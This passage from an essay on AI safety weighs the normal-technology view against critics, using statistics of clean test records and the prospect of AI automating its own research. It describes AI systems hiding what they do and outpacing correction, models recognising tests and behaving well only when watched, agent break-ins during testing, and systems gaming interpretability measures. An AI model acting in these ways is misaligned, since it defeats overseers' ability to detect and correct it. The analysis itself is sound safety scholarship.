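People have been able to study and respond to every AI failure so far, which favours the normal-technology view. But the 2026 break-ins happened while developers were testing their models, before most customers had adopted them, so slow adoption by businesses would not have prevented the break-ins. This weakens the claim that the pace of invention matters little for safety, at least for agents that can reach the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that ordinary precautions, such as properly isolating the tests, would have prevented much of the damage.

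A commenter on *Irretrievability* described the problem in terms of control theory, the engineering of keeping systems on course. A system becomes unrecoverable if it goes wrong faster than its controllers can notice and correct it. NASA could no longer correct Viking once the antenna turned away, and it never noticed the vapour collecting in Mars Observer. More capable AI could make correction harder by acting faster than people can respond and by hiding what it does. It could also help people detect problems, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. People can notice and correct errors in current systems in time, but that doesn't establish whether they could do so with systems able to resist correction.

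### Repairing the existing design

Both optimistic arguments include substantial concessions to critics of the standard design. Narayanan and Kapoor think that training models to refuse harmful requests is brittle and will probably remain so, because harm depends on context that the model doesn't have. For example, a model asked for a persuasive e-mail has no information about whether the sender is advertising shoes or stealing passwords. They would put the main defences in e-mail filters, safer browsers and better-protected computers, and they expect the same defences to help against a misaligned AI.

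LeCun is even more critical of the current design. The Effective Altruism Forum post reports that he agrees with many safety researchers that autoregressive models, which produce text one piece at a time, are uncontrollable, but thinks they are too weak to be a threat. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are safe by design, unlike language models, which developers try to make safe by fine-tuning. His comparison with jets is therefore a prediction about the design he hopes will replace language models, and citing it to defend the current design contradicts his other statements.

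Protections outside the model resemble the cooling towers that utilities added to nuclear plants, because they reduce the harm without changing the central design. They work best where people know what they are protecting and how it would be attacked. But the problem that cooling towers address doesn't get harder each year, whereas each new AI model may find ways around protections that stopped the last one.

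### Alternatives and independent critics

For some important decisions, organisations already normally use the alternative to the standard AI design. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 ways organisations use software to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used transformers. Rudin's preference for readable models is therefore more realistic than the publicity around AI might suggest.

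Nobody has a comparable substitute for a general-purpose language model. LeCun's proposed replacement trains a network to predict a simplified description of what will happen, ignoring details that nobody could predict. But he says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that AI still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs. Society could also decline to build superintelligence. Companies adopted Rust when it solved a problem for them, but declining to build superintelligence would give them no product to sell.

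As for independence, Jedlička observes that a few large companies control leading AI research, with support from investors and governments. LeCun admitted to TIME that working at Meta somewhat influenced his opinion. He has also warned that ideas in company laboratories can move up the hierarchy unchallenged, and he does not count unpublished work as research because researchers can fool themselves when they don't publish.

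Critics of AI are still much freer than critics of leaded petrol were in the 1930s. Universities, charities and outside evaluators publish objections, and no regulator has ordered them to stop. Their main difficulty is that they need a company's cooperation to examine an unreleased model or its training records. By contrast, anyone could test a C program, and Patterson could measure lead without Ethyl's permission.

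### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a model completes n independent tests without a dangerous failure. If it fails with probability p each time, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, or about 1 in 333. A model that failed on average once in 500 tasks would still have a 13.5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. At a million tasks a day, a failure rate of 1 in 333 would mean about 3,000 failures a day.

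To exclude failure rates above one in a million, a developer would need about 3 million clean tests. Aircraft designers generally have to show an even lower rate, less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would need more than 80 years without such a failure to demonstrate this from its record alone. Engineers therefore test the parts separately and calculate how often they would fail together. If two independent pumps each fail on one flight in 100,000, both will fail on about one flight in 10 billion. Nobody can yet divide a large neural network into parts whose failures they understand this well, so its developers have to rely more heavily on its record.

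A record of clean tests applies to a particular model, so a new model starts without one. If a developer gave each of five successive models 1,000 clean tests, combining them would lower the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1 in 1,667, but only if all five had the same failure rate. Someone who thinks the newest model may behave quite differently should use only its own 1,000 tests, which give a bound of about 1 in 333.

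The bound is weaker still if the model can recognise a test. Suppose it recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well in those, but otherwise behaves as it would in real use. The bound on its failure rate in real use becomes:

p ≈ 3 / [n × (1 − r)]

If a model recognises 90% of its tests as tests, 1,000 clean results count as only 100, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises to 3%, or 1 in 33. If it recognises them all, the results are no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. This is a practical concern, since researchers have already read words such as "fictional" from Claude's internal patterns during a test that it passed.

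Copies of one model share its faults, so testing 1,000 copies on nearly the same task may amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent trials. A count of failures also ignores how serious they are. Even a very low upper bound on the rate of ordinary mistakes would not address Yudkowsky's objection, because no safe test can include the situation he fears. The gradual adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe provides more relevant evidence than laboratory tests, but only about the powers that people have already given the system.

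### Designs that change within a few years

Utilities ran the same reactors for decades, so they gained experience with one design. AI companies, by contrast, often replace their leading models within a year, though the transformer has remained dominant for most of a decade despite its well-known limitations. An objection to transformers can therefore be much older than any model in use, and the best evidence about it may concern a model that nobody runs any more.

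Rapid replacement has advantages. A company can withdraw a dangerous model from its own servers in a day, whereas removing lead from American petrol took about 20 years. However, it can't recall a model whose weights people have downloaded. Frequent new versions also give developers more chances to correct a fault, but outside researchers may need months to study a model thoroughly, and its maker can then reply that the next version has fixed the problem.

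The normalisation of deviance can occur even when AI systems change rapidly. Engineers have less time to get used to any one system, but they can become used to a type of fault that each new model inherits, such as prompt injection.

How fast a new design spreads also varies more than the example of electricity suggests. LeCun recalls in *Learning Abstractions* that nearly all speech recognition on mobile phones used neural networks within 18 months of the first papers showing an improvement. The risk was low, and companies could change their software without making customers change their habits. Programming agents are similarly easy to install, but their mistakes can do much more damage.

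### Builders who object

Some of the people building AI say publicly that it could be catastrophic. Weinberg, who ran a laboratory that developed reactors, voiced doubts about them and lost his job, but some of the people warning about AI run the companies building it. The biologists who paused their gene-splicing experiments in 1974 are a closer precedent, because they too objected to work they wanted to do. But they stopped before most laboratories had taken up the technique, and they could use mice to test some of the dangers they feared most. AI companies have mostly kept building while they warn, and they can't safely test the outcome that worries them most.

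Yudkowsky argues that the chief executives of AI companies are a self-selected group, because nobody who considered the project hopeless would agree to lead it. If he is right, objections from inside the industry will usually be about how to build AI rather than whether to build it. This would make absorption likely even if every insider were sincere.

Warnings from insiders also affect what happens next. Jedlička uses the example of a bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could likewise cause great social disruption before such AI exists, which he calls a "social singularity". An executive's warning might lead to strict laws or persuade a rival government to hurry. If the laws then prevented an accident, people might remember the warning as a false alarm, so the later safety record would be a poor test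 of whether the executive had been right.

### AI research on its own design

AI now does a growing share of the work of improving AI, whereas reactors didn't help engineers design reactors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this automation to increase gradually. Even gradual automation could affect whether the standard design stays in place, by making it easier to improve that design or to explore others.

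*The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) makes both arguments about science in general. It compares science to gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small changes that each reduce its errors. Gradient descent can stop at a solution that no small change would improve, even if a very different solution would be much better. The paper argues that scientists get stuck in the same way because their training, journals and grants reward small steps from existing methods.

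AI might help because its training data describes methods that researchers abandoned, and it has no career to protect. Mabrok's example is a theory of how wings produce lift, published by Haithem Taha and a colleague in 2022, which uses a nineteenth-century principle that the pioneers of flight had never applied. Taha had studied the history of mechanics for years before he saw how to use it. An AI system could search for such matches between old ideas and current problems much faster. But Mabrok's claim that AI escapes human habits of thought is doubtful, since a language model learns from researchers' writing, which includes their reasons for dismissing unfashionable ideas.

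Mabrok also warns that AI could strengthen lock-in by making existing methods more productive, so that researchers give up more by leaving them. He says that most current uses of AI in science do this, though he gives no figures. The volume of papers might also strengthen lock-in. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of more than a billion citations by Johan Chu and James Evans, who found that it is harder for new ideas to gain attention in fields that publish more papers. If AI systems write many more papers about AI, an unfamiliar design may become even harder to notice.

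Lock-in depends on whether AI speeds up research on the standard design more than research on its rivals. Suppose a rival is 50 points behind on a measure of usefulness, and gains 15 points a year while the standard design gains 10. It will catch up in ten years. If AI makes research on both designs four times as fast, the rival will catch up in two and a half years. But if AI makes research on the standard design four times as fast and research on the rival only twice as fast, the standard design will gain 40 points a year and the rival 30, so the rival will never catch up.

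The last case seems the most likely if companies pursue only their own interests. They can quickly test a small change to the standard design, while a new design might need years of work before it was worth testing at scale. LeCun expects people to go on choosing what AI systems investigate, as a professor directs students. If so, a government or charity could counter the bias toward the standard design by paying for AI systems to work on neglected ones. It would still need computing power to test them and, for some designs, different chips.

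Making alternative designs easier to explore wouldn't necessarily lead to safer ones either. An AI system told to find a more capable replacement for the transformer might find one that is even harder to interpret. Researchers would have to include interpretability and control in the goal, and check that the system hadn't merely learned to score well on the measures used for them.
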